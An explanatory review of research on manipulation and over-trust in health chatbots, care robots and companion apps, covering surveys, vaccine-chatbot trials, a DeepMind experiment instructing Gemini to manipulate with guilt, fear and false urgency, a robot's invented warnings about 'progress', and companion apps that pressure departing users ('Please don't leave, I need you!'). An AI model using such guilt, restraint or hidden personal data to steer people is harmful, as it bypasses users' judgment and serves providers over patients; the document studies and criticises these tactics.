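# Manipulative Design and Over-Trust in Health Chatbots and Care Robots

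## What manipulation and over-trust mean in health AI, and how they are measured

Health chatbots and care robots answer questions about illness, keep people company or help with daily care. Most are conversational agents, software that holds a dialogue in text or speech. The text kind is usually called a chatbot. Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), a kind of AI trained on large amounts of text. An embodied agent is a conversational agent with a body, either a physical robot or an animated figure on a screen. Researchers worry mainly that a design may push people into choices they would not otherwise make (manipulation) and that people may believe the machine when it is wrong (over-trust). The meanings of both terms are less settled than everyday use suggests.

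### The systems and their users

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini also answer medical questions. Companion apps offer a simulated friend or partner, and wellness apps offer coaching on mood, sleep or exercise. Care robots in private homes and nursing homes remind people to take medicines or keep them company.

Use of general chatbots has grown quickly. In June 2026, 51% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use AI chatbots. In August 2024, 33% had ever used one, though Pew worded the question differently then. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports, from the same June survey of 3,488 adults, that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15%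 to help decide whether to see a doctor. A wrong answer could probably do the most harm in that last use. Health use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. Among the health users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. These ratings don't establish that the information was accurate, because someone who had received a confident wrong answer might well give the same rating.

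OpenAI's own counts cover the whole world and are much larger. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gave the January figure as 230 million. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that healthcare accounted for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. These are a vendor's figures, and the July count includes people who want a healthier routine as well as people trying to understand a lab result. Some users ask on another person's behalf, so the person who trusts the answer is not the one who bears the consequences. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reported an OpenAI estimate of more than 40 million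 US messages a week about healthcare for someone else.

Pew also asked what people think of chatbots as support for loneliness, depression and stress, which companion and wellness apps aim to address. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 39% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. Among adults under 30, 49% think they do more to hurt. Four in ten people aged 65 and over were unsure. These results are opinions, mostly about other people's use, and do not measure harm.

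### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means trying to change what someone believes or does through reasons or appeals that the person could recognise and weigh. Suppose a man tells a chatbot he has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot is using persuasion if it explains how far the tablets lower his risk of a stroke, lists the common side effects and leaves the decision to him.

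Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, for example through guilt, false urgency or hidden interests. If the reply tells the man that a decent father would not gamble with his children's future, and the app's owner earns an undisclosed commission on the tablets, the reply is manipulative even if its advice is medically sound.

Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. A company deceives its customers if it has its chatbot cite a nonexistent clinical trial to sell a supplement. LLMs also invent trials by accident. This misleads customers just as much, but most people would call it an error because nobody intended to cause the false belief.

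*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in LLMs, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in much the same way. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use the words differently in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper. They count manipulation as one kind of persuasion, call the honest kind "rational persuasion", and treat deception as a special case of manipulation. The difference is largely one of labels, but it affects how one reads results, because an AI they describe as "persuasive" may or may not have manipulated anyone.

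The harder disagreement is over what it means to bypass someone's judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation under hidden influence, trickery and pressure, and finds gaps in each. The hidden-influence account fits the framing of medical risks. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", although the odds are the same. The account fits guilt trips badly, because the target usually notices them. The trickery account covers guilt trips if excessive guilt counts as something a person can be tricked into, but it leaves out nagging. The pressure account covers nagging, and also a doctor who makes clear that refusing a drug would upset them, so that an unconvinced patient takes it to keep the peace. A broader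 definition that called every non-rational influence manipulative would include graphic pictures of what smoking does, which few people regard as manipulation.

Intent is a second source of dispute, and it is harder to settle for machines. A wellness app that tests many notifications and keeps the ones that bring users back could settle on messages that make people feel guilty, even if no designer asked for that. For this reason, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent, in the paper's sense, if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour serves some objective. A companion app trained to maximise time in conversation has an incentive to keep a lonely user talking, whether or not anyone wanted that.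 Intent is much harder to establish, because the usual definitions require knowing what the system predicts and values, and neither is directly observable in an LLM. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers are responsible in either case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several answers to whether software without intentions can manipulate people. One can drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that such software manipulates, or speak of manipulation in a looser sense. Another proposal defines manipulation as influencing people without caring how the influence works. This definition seems the most usable for health products because an auditor can find out whether a company checked how its messages work on people.

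The third dispute is about whose interest the influence serves. A dark pattern is a design choice that steers users against their own intention or interest, toward what serves the provider. A nudge gently steers users toward what is supposed to be good for them. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, use that contrast but concede that the boundary can be fuzzy, since even a reminder to eat healthily can harm people by shaming them. An exercise app that shames its user into a daily walk may improve both the user's health and the company's engagement figures. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) likewise describes rational persuasion and manipulation as hard to separate in practice, because many exchanges contain some of each.

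Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. In their account, process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and every manipulation causes it. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. The man with the blood-pressure tablets suffers process harm from the guilt trip even if the tablets save his life. Lawmakers have tended to focus on outcomes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

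### Measuring manipulation with two invented supplements

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of harm in nine experiments with 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms in the UK, the US and India. The experiments used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covered public policy, finance and health. The health participants believed they were testing an AI health platform. Each picked sleep, digestion or inflammation and read about two fictitious supplements. One worked better but carried more risk of side effects, while the other was milder and less reliable. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more, and marked it again.

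The groups learned more in different ways. A control group turned over information cards that favoured one supplement. A second group chatted for at least five turns with the model, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of promoting one supplement and told not to invent misinformation or deceive. For a third group, the researchers told the model to pursue the hidden goal with specific manipulative cues. The eight cues included appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. Afterwards, participants could give up part of their bonus payment for a trial of the supplement, or ask to consult a health adviser.

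The model with manipulative instructions moved more people across the midpoint of the scale, from preferring one supplement to preferring the other, than either the cards or the model with only a hidden goal. The model with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had. In health, the three groups did not differ significantly in whether people gave up money or asked for an adviser. So the manipulation changed stated preferences, but there is no good evidence here that it changed behaviour.

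For process harm, the researchers had another LLM label the manipulative cues in each reply, but only in the policy conversations, where they had checked its labels against human ones. In those conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the model had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed people's minds on policy about equally. Counting manipulative cues therefore gives a fair picture of how a system behaves but poorly predicts its effect on people.

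The participants were online volunteers choosing between made-up products with a small bonus at stake. Results from India also differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure, so the findings may not apply to other groups, including people who are ill.

### Why people believe machines

People respond socially to computers even when they know better. Alberts and colleagues trace this finding, known as "computers are social actors", to simple laboratory studies in the 1990s, in which people applied social norms and expectations to machines with no obvious human features. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who developed the idea, held that people do this mindlessly and would call it silly if asked directly. Anthropomorphic cues, such as a name, a face, small talk or claimed feelings, strengthen the response. Designers can exploit these cues, for example with a phone notification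 that reads "I miss you". In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) link the response to trust. They let 60 online participants adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders, and the participants saw the chatbot as more human-like and reported greater trust. The tasks, such as talking through a nightmare, had no right answers, so the results cannot show whether that trust was warranted.

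The machine heuristic works in almost the opposite way. It is a mental shortcut in which people assume that something is objective and accurate because a machine produced it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an article on research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, describes this as a common assumption. The negative machine heuristic is the tendency to believe that machines lack intuition and a human touch. One person can hold both beliefs, and trust software to read a blood test while doubting its advice about grief. A warm conversational manner may then remove the doubt without weakening the belief that the software is objective, which would be a problem in a system that makes mistakes.

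Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists described it in pilots before others looked for it in doctors who use decision software. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, such as taking the dose a chatbot gives when the leaflet in the box gives a different one. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as ignoring chest pain because the chatbot never mentioned the heart. This can happen even to people who don't think highly of machines, because accepting the answer on the screen is easier than fetching the leaflet. Lay users also lack the training that pilots and doctors can fall back on, so for most patients the only protection is to check the answer against another source before accepting it.

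### Trust, reliance and how to score them

Trust is an attitude, which *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an MIT AgeLab essay by Yarza Navarro-Schär, defines as a readiness to depend on a system and bear the risk of its errors. Over-trust is more confidence in a system than its reliability warrants. The essay's example is a Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT repeatedly classified his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, while people around him urged him to go to hospital. In July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Too little trust can also be harmful, because people then turn down good help.

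Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer and acting on it. Trust and reliance often go together, but a person who distrusts chatbots may still follow one's advice when no doctor is available, and a person who rates a chatbot highly may ignore its recommendations. Questionnaires can measure trust, but to measure reliance, researchers have to observe what people do with answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong.

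Four quantities are enough for most purposes. Let *a* be the share of right answers that a person accepts, and *o* the share of wrong answers they accept.

- Over-reliance is *o*.
- Under-reliance, the share of right answers rejected, is 1 − *a*.
- Calibrated trust is *a* − *o*.

The "calibrated trust" score measures behaviour, although trust is an attitude. It is 1 for someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, and 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The calculation is the same as for Youden's index, a score for diagnostic tests, with the user as the test and right answers as the disease.

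Take an invented chatbot that gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, to three invented users.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overall acceptance | *a* | *o* | 1 − *a* | *a* − *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 72 | 4 | 76% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Carla | 60 | 16 | 76% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

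Anna accepts every answer, including the 20 wrong ones. Ben rejects 16 of the wrong answers, but also eight right ones. Carla accepts as many answers as Ben, but 16 of hers are wrong, compared with four of his. She does slightly worse than if she had accepted answers at random.

Overall acceptance cannot distinguish Ben from Carla because it combines the two rates. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, overall acceptance equals *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *o*. When *p* is 0.8, acceptance of right answers counts four times as much as acceptance of wrong ones, and this imbalance grows as the chatbot gets more accurate. If 95 of 100 answers are right, accepting every wrong answer instead of none raises the total by only five percentage points. The number of users who followed a chatbot's advice, which a company might report, is therefore very little evidence of safety. An experiment that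 shows people only wrong answers measures *o* but not *a*, so it cannot distinguish people who misjudge this particular system from people who would accept anything.

The difference *a* − *o* can give the same score to users who behave differently. A user who accepts 56 of the 80 right answers and none of the wrong ones scores 0.70, the same as Ben, although that user is cautious and Ben is fairly trusting. The difference also counts all mistakes equally, so a bad tip about vitamins weighs as much as advice to stay at home with a pulmonary embolism. Wherever a study allows it, *o* and 1 − *a* should therefore appear next to the difference, along with a description of what the wrong answers would have done to a person who followed them.

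## Chatbots and robots built to persuade patients toward healthier choices

Health services have long used leaflets, reminders and doctors' advice to persuade people. Some researchers now want to give part of that work to chatbots and robots, which can answer objections and adapt to the listener. Their designers want to help patients, but it is still unclear how well machine persuasion works and whether a good purpose excuses methods that would count as manipulation in an advertisement.

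### A chatbot for parents who hesitate over the HPV vaccine

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted virus, prevents about 90% of the cancers associated with it, but US adolescent vaccination rates have stalled at around 60%. In a randomised trial, a University of Pennsylvania team tested whether a short chatbot conversation could change hesitant parents' minds. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2026, according to Penn LDI's *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation*.

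The researchers recruited 1,297 parents in the US, the UK and Canada through two online survey platforms. Each had a child of eligible age, roughly 11 to 17, who had not had the vaccine or whose status the parent did not know. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within 12 months at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100. About a week later, one group saw no message and a second read around 600 words of government health material. The other two groups talked to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to encourage vaccination and given it each parent's main reason for hesitating. One version wrote in the model's usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points. The other used a chatty tone and wrote no more than three sentences at a time, because earlier research suggested that informality makes people more receptive. Parents in the reading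 and chatbot groups had to spend at least three minutes on the task.

The table gives the gain in intention over the group that saw no message, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Group | Straight after | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, short and chatty | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

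The usual-style chatbot did about as well as the government material at first, and the chatty one did significantly worse. By day 45, only the material still had a statistically significant effect. Average intention to vaccinate was then two to three points higher among parents who had read the material than among those who had used either chatbot, but neither gap was statistically significant. Scheffler, in *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, a university news article, reports the parents' higher intention as a finding. The trial gives good evidence that the chatbots had no advantage over the material, but only weak evidence that they were worse.

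No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the group without a message. Only 82 parents in the whole trial said by day 45 that their child had gone to get the vaccine, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. The chatbot groups also lost more parents. In each, more than 30 opened the second survey but never answered the main question, compared with nine in the group that read the material. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which is reliable only if the parents who left resembled those who stayed.

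The choice of comparison matters a great deal. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior researcher, told Scheffler. In an earlier US trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, a similar chatbot did better than a government brochure, but Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and answered the questions in the same sitting.

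A Chinese trial of 2,671 parents in 180 classes had a more encouraging result. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave some parents of schoolgirls access to a chatbot for two weeks, while others received usual care. In the chatbot group, 49.1% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in the other group. The chatbot group was also more likely to book or obtain a vaccination. However, willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups. More than 70% of the parents were willing from the start, so perhaps the chatbot mostly helped them act on a decision they had already made. The trial had no group that received ordinary written material, so we can't tell whether a leaflet would have had the same effect.

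Warmth did not obviously help in the Penn trial either. Parents rated the usual-style chatbot as more empathetic than the government material, but it persuaded them no better. Parents' intentions tended to be higher when conversations contained more appeals to experts and to protecting the community, and lower when they contained more personal empathy. The link between empathy and lower intentions could arise simply because a chatbot offers more sympathy to a parent who keeps objecting.

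### A robot's script for reluctant physiotherapy patients

The Penn chatbots had one personal fact about each parent. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how the information an agent has affects its persuasion. They asked ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model, to play a social robot that enters a patient's room to take them to physiotherapy. The patient, a fictional elderly person, had four fixed lines: they say they are not in the mood, refuse again, mention knee pain, and finally say they feel as if they have the flu.

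The researchers generated 14 such dialogues and changed only the instructions at the start. The basic version gave the model its role and the goal of persuading. Other versions added up to three kinds of information:

- about the agent itself: that it was expressive, assertive or both
- about the patient: that they were 85, had been an administrative assistant, or both
- about the situation: that it was 10 a.m., a long description of the benefits of physiotherapy, or both

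In nearly all the dialogues, the model combined sympathy with talk of the benefits. It stopped persuading in all 14 once the patient mentioned the flu. Its replies to the knee pain were less reassuring, because most suggested that an adjusted session might help and three strongly recommended one, although the model had no information about what was wrong with the knee. Vonschallen and colleagues found no manipulative tactics, which seems a little generous. In three dialogues the model referred to the patient's earlier achievements in therapy, and in one it warned that "skipping your session might set you back in your progress", although none of the instructions mentioned any progress.

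For the second part of the study, 27 Swiss volunteers with an average age of 36 read five of the dialogues. They rated each message for assertiveness, for expressiveness, and for whether the robot would have convinced them had they been the patient. Perceived assertiveness had the strongest link to persuasiveness, with a standardised coefficient of 0.74 (0 means no link), compared with 0.18 for expressiveness. The personality instructions raised persuasiveness through these two impressions, with an indirect effect of 0.29, and age and past profession did so more weakly, at 0.12. Information about the situation made no significant difference, probably because the model could already describe the benefits of physiotherapy and used the time of day only in greetings.

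These numbers warrant some caution. One of the four statements in the assertiveness scale was that the message is motivating, which is close to calling it persuasive, so part of the 0.74 probably comes from asking nearly the same question twice. Only one dialogue represented each set of instructions. The raters were also healthy enough to spend an hour on a survey and had mostly good memories of their own physiotherapy, so an 85-year-old with a sore knee may well find an assertive robot less convincing, or harder to resist, than they did.

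### What a persuasive agent knows

The three kinds of information come from the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, a general theory set out in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026). In this model, an agent's knowledge shapes what it says and how it says it. The user then forms views of the message and the agent, which together determine whether the user's feelings, beliefs or behaviour change. "Knowledge" covers both what the underlying AI learned in training and what a designer or a conversation adds later. A designer cannot fully predict what an LLM will write, but can decide what information it receives.

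Self-knowledge is the agent's information about its own role, personality and abilities. A designer can use it to instruct a robot to say it is not a doctor and refer the patient to one. The same kind of instruction can also make a chatbot pose as an expert, or change its personality mid-conversation to whatever seems to work.

User-knowledge covers a person's age, preferences, mood and past conversations. A robot can use it to suggest exercises that an 85-year-old can do, but a company can also use it to find out what a lonely or frightened person responds to.

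Context-knowledge includes the surroundings, the facts of the topic and knowledge of persuasion. One persuasion technique is the foot in the door, in which a small request prepares the way for a larger one. A robot might ask a patient to sit up, then to stand, then to come to the session. A sales chatbot could use the same technique to move a customer from a free sample to a subscription. Chatbots and robots can also misuse knowledge of the situation, for example by pressing a patient late in the evening when they are too tired to argue.

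In *Knowledge is power?*, Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues ran a first test of the model with 113 people, mostly young women and many of them students. Participants divided up resources, for example six hours of exercise among cardio, strength and flexibility training. A chat agent that looked like the robot Pepper then promoted whichever option they had given the least, and they could revise their split. If someone moved from one hour of cardio to five, the score was 80%, because they had added four of a possible five hours.

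There was only partial evidence that knowledge of the user and the context made the agent more persuasive, and the personality instructions had no significant effect. This is almost the reverse of the physiotherapy result. It is probably the better guide to influence, because these participants made their own choices, though imaginary ones, while the physiotherapy raters judged how convincing a text sounded.

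The set-up also shows how easily the same knowledge could be misused. The agent promoted cardio only because the person had chosen little of it, without any indication that more would be good for them. In some conditions it received the person's score on a questionnaire about their tendency to conform, along with instructions to use personal information only implicitly, so as not to seem intrusive. The participants had agreed to take part in research, but in a commercial health app, hidden use of such a score would clearly be manipulation.

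Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel suggest restricting what an agent knows about users and situations as one protection against manipulation. This makes sense for user data, but withholding facts about the topic could backfire. Agents without those facts sometimes made things up, such as recommending smoothies that were not on the menu or quoting growth forecasts for invented companies.

### What a body and a voice add

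A robot can use its voice, face and hands as well as words. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel summarise experiments, mostly with scripted robots, in which robots were made more persuasive by the speed and pitch of their voice, the direction of their gaze, and their head movements, gestures and facial expressions. Feedback, such as a smile when the person did well and a frown when they did not, also made robots more persuasive. Expressiveness may have mattered so little in the physiotherapy study because readers of a transcript see only a label such as "slow speech".

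A robot in a position of authority, such as a nurse or an instructor, may be less persuasive than one that acts as a peer. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had the robot Pepper try to influence people's answers in attention and memory tasks. They varied whether it acted as a peer or an authority figure, and whether it controlled financial rewards or penalties. They concluded that robots should behave as peers who offer positive incentives. Still, most people in the authority condition were following Pepper's hints by the end, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*

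This doesn't necessarily contradict the physiotherapy study, where assertiveness helped most, because being assertive means speaking clearly and confidently, which a friend can do as well as a boss. Saunderson explains in the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* that formal authority comes from a role, such as parent or teacher. People may accept confident suggestions from a machine but resent it if it claims the right to give orders.

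Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts* draws the opposite lesson from the same experiment, arguing that a friendly robot is not necessarily more ethical because robots that pretend to be friends could be more manipulative. A patient taking orders from a robot at least knows that it is trying to control them, but may not realise this when doing a favour for a robot "friend".

### Whether a good goal justifies the method

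If a robot could get more patients to physiotherapy by making them feel guilty, a paternalist would have a serious case for using it. Paternalism is the view that one may sometimes override or steer a person's choice for that person's own good. Lost mobility can be permanent, while guilt usually passes, and a patient who is not in the mood today may be glad tomorrow that the robot insisted. Leaving patients alone does not guarantee a free choice either, since pain, low spirits and false information also influence them. The case for pressure is in one way stronger with the HPV vaccine, because a parent who refuses it puts a child at risk. But that argument is about protecting someone else, so it would not justify pressing adults about their own health.

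The autonomy objection is that people have a right to make decisions about their own bodies by weighing reasons, even if they decide badly. On this view, a guilt trip harms patients by bypassing their reasoning, and that is enough reason to avoid it. A more practical objection, which I expect would persuade even some paternalists, is that the machine or whoever set its goal may be wrong about what is good for the patient. If a chatbot gives a bad argument for exercising on a painful knee, the patient can answer by describing the pain, but a guilt trip gives them no argument to answer. The goal may not even be the patient's health, since a nursing home may want to fill its sessions, and a developer worried about lawsuits may prefer a chatbot that tends to discourage medication.

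There is little evidence so far that manipulation achieves anything honest persuasion cannot. In the Penn trial, a page of government text did at least as well as a personalised chatbot. In Google DeepMind's supplement experiments, manipulation shifted stated preferences but had no significant effect on behaviour. *Knowledge is power?* also cites a review of 30 meta-analyses, which concluded that individual features of a message, such as telling a story or stressing losses instead of gains, make little difference. Guilt might still get patients to attend more physiotherapy sessions, but the paternalist argument needs evidence that it would, and that the patients would be better off.

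A middle position allows persuasion for a patient's good under certain conditions, including disclosure. Users should know that they are talking to a machine, what it is designed to persuade them to do, who chose that goal and which personal data it uses. Instructing a chatbot to use personal data without saying so does not meet this condition. Disclosure alone is not enough, because people can recognise pressure and still yield to it. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) had 360 online participants talk to chatbots that asked for charity donations. Participants trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, yet tended to give more. The effect on donations was uncertain and the setting was not medical, but the result is a reason to doubt that suspicion protects people from persuasion.

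Truthfulness is a second condition. In the Penn trial, a clinician checked 50 chatbot replies and judged all of them accurate and appropriate. These replies had already been classed as rich in evidence, so the result is weaker evidence about the others. The physiotherapy agent's talk of progress clearly fails this condition. A chatbot can also mislead with true statements if it leaves out inconvenient ones. Side effects were the parents' most important listed reason for not vaccinating, so a chatbot that promotes the vaccine has to answer questions about them fully, even if some parents then decide against vaccination.

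The most disputed condition is that refusing should be easy. A nursing-home resident cannot get away from a bedside robot as easily as a parent can close a browser window. Physiotherapists and caregivers in the Swiss group's earlier research wanted a robot to try three times before giving up, unless persuasion could cause physical harm. By that standard, Vonschallen and colleagues count it as a weakness that in four of the 14 dialogues the agent offered alternatives after only two refusals. For patient autonomy, those four were probably the best. The two views conflict less if the robot changes its approach with each attempt. Asking why the patient is reluctant and then offering a shorter session gives them new options, whereas repeating the request wears them down, much as some companion apps do to users who try to say goodbye. After a clear no, the robot could leave and tell a human carer.

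## Companion apps that pressure users who say goodbye

Many companion apps earn more if people stay longer, so the companies behind them have a reason to make leaving hard. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a Harvard Business School study of how such apps reply when a user tries to leave. Unlike Google DeepMind's health experiment with invented supplements, the study found that manipulation changed what people did, if only for a minute or two.

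### Why a goodbye is worth money

Users can leave a companion app by closing it, but a sizeable minority say goodbye first, much as they would with a friend. In three datasets of real use, 23.2%, 11.5% and 11.8% of users said goodbye before leaving. The figure of "nearly a quarter" in the working paper's closing discussion fits only the highest of the three. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that the share rose steeply after longer conversations and passed half on some apps.

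A user who says goodbye gives a companion app what Julian De Freitas, who led the study, described to Harvard Gazette as a "voluntary signal". The app receives it while the user is still reading, whereas a shopping site can only guess when a visitor is about to leave. The user is also following the rules of polite conversation, so if the app replies with a question, leaving without answering feels rude, even to someone who knows that nobody is there to take offence.

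### What six apps replied

The researchers audited five popular companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai) and a wellness app called Flourish. An OpenAI model played the user and, after four exchanges of small talk, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies per app. Only the apps' side of the conversation was real, although the researchers describe "1,200 real farewells" in the abstract.

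Two people then sorted the replies, agreeing almost perfectly, and found six tactics. The last column gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to a little over 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
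| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a selfie | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The chatbot "grabs" the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies and Talkie in 57%, compared with 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Some of this variation may come from the characters. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend is more likely to give a possessive reply.

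Flourish produced no manipulative replies. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Its result shows that a chatbot can let users leave without pressuring them. The legal form may not be the reason, because Flourish also differs from the other apps in its purpose and design.

An early version of the working paper put the overall rate of manipulative replies at 43%, but the revised version and later accounts put it at 37.4%. The lower figure is the average for the five companion apps, with 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Excluding both Flourish and Chai gives 43.4%, so the early figure may have covered only four apps, but this is a guess based on the published counts. The revised paper's discussion still says "nearly half", which seems to be left over from the early version.

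Each figure covers replies of very different severity. A human friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. The two harshest tactics, emotional neglect and restraint, appeared in at most 13% of the companion apps' replies, which is still a lot for a conversation that had lasted only a few minutes.

### What the replies made people do

In the first experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent a pre-written goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit (the researchers left out ignoring the goodbye). Participants could then press an on-screen button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They earned a small bonus for the extra time but did not know this beforehand.

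The table gives the average number of messages and seconds after Jessie's reply. The last column comes from a later experiment in which 1,137 other people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages | Seconds | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 (not significant) |
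| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 (not significant) |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics tested kept people longer than the neutral reply did. Harvard Gazette reports this for six tactics, but the experiment did not test the sixth. The study's best-known figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. It is so large mainly because people who got the neutral reply, a polite goodbye, hardly ever wrote back. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added between three and four messages and about 80 seconds to a conversation.

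The comparison may also somewhat overstate how powerful the tactics are. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is an unfinished remark, and most people will ask what the thing is. The neutral reply wished users a peaceful day and gave them nothing to answer. Another group that received a friendly, harmless question would have helped separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of keeping the conversation open.

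Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity statistically explained the longer stays after the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger explained extra messages and words under every tactic, but not extra time, probably because people sent a quick protest and left. Enjoyment explained none of the effects, which counts against the defence that people stay because they are having fun. These links are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers could randomly assign only the replies, and participants reported their feelings after the chat had ended.

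The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, so much of what a company would count as engagement was people trying to end the chat. About 43% of the people were polite, including one who told Jessie, "You have been more than enough". About 15% pushed back, including one who asked "Are you threatening me?" after the restraint message.

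A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the tactic works better after a longer chat. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked as well after five minutes as after 15. De Freitas concluded in the Harvard Gazette that nobody should feel immune. The result shows that the tactic needs no emotional bond, but a ten-minute difference is weak evidence of how it affects someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

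### What the tactics cost the company

Restraint and emotional neglect seem to be bad for business. People who read those replies were much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. On a scale from 0 to 100, their agreement that the company deserved a lawsuit averaged 37 for restraint and 31 for neglect, compared with 17 for the neutral reply. The app was made up, though, and people attached to a real companion might be more forgiving.

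Messages that used fear of missing out kept people longest, yet did not significantly worsen any of these measures. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. In his own data, though, readers rated the message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they apparently noticed something but did not mind much. In his 2026 summary, De Freitas adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent, so recognising the trick may give some protection.

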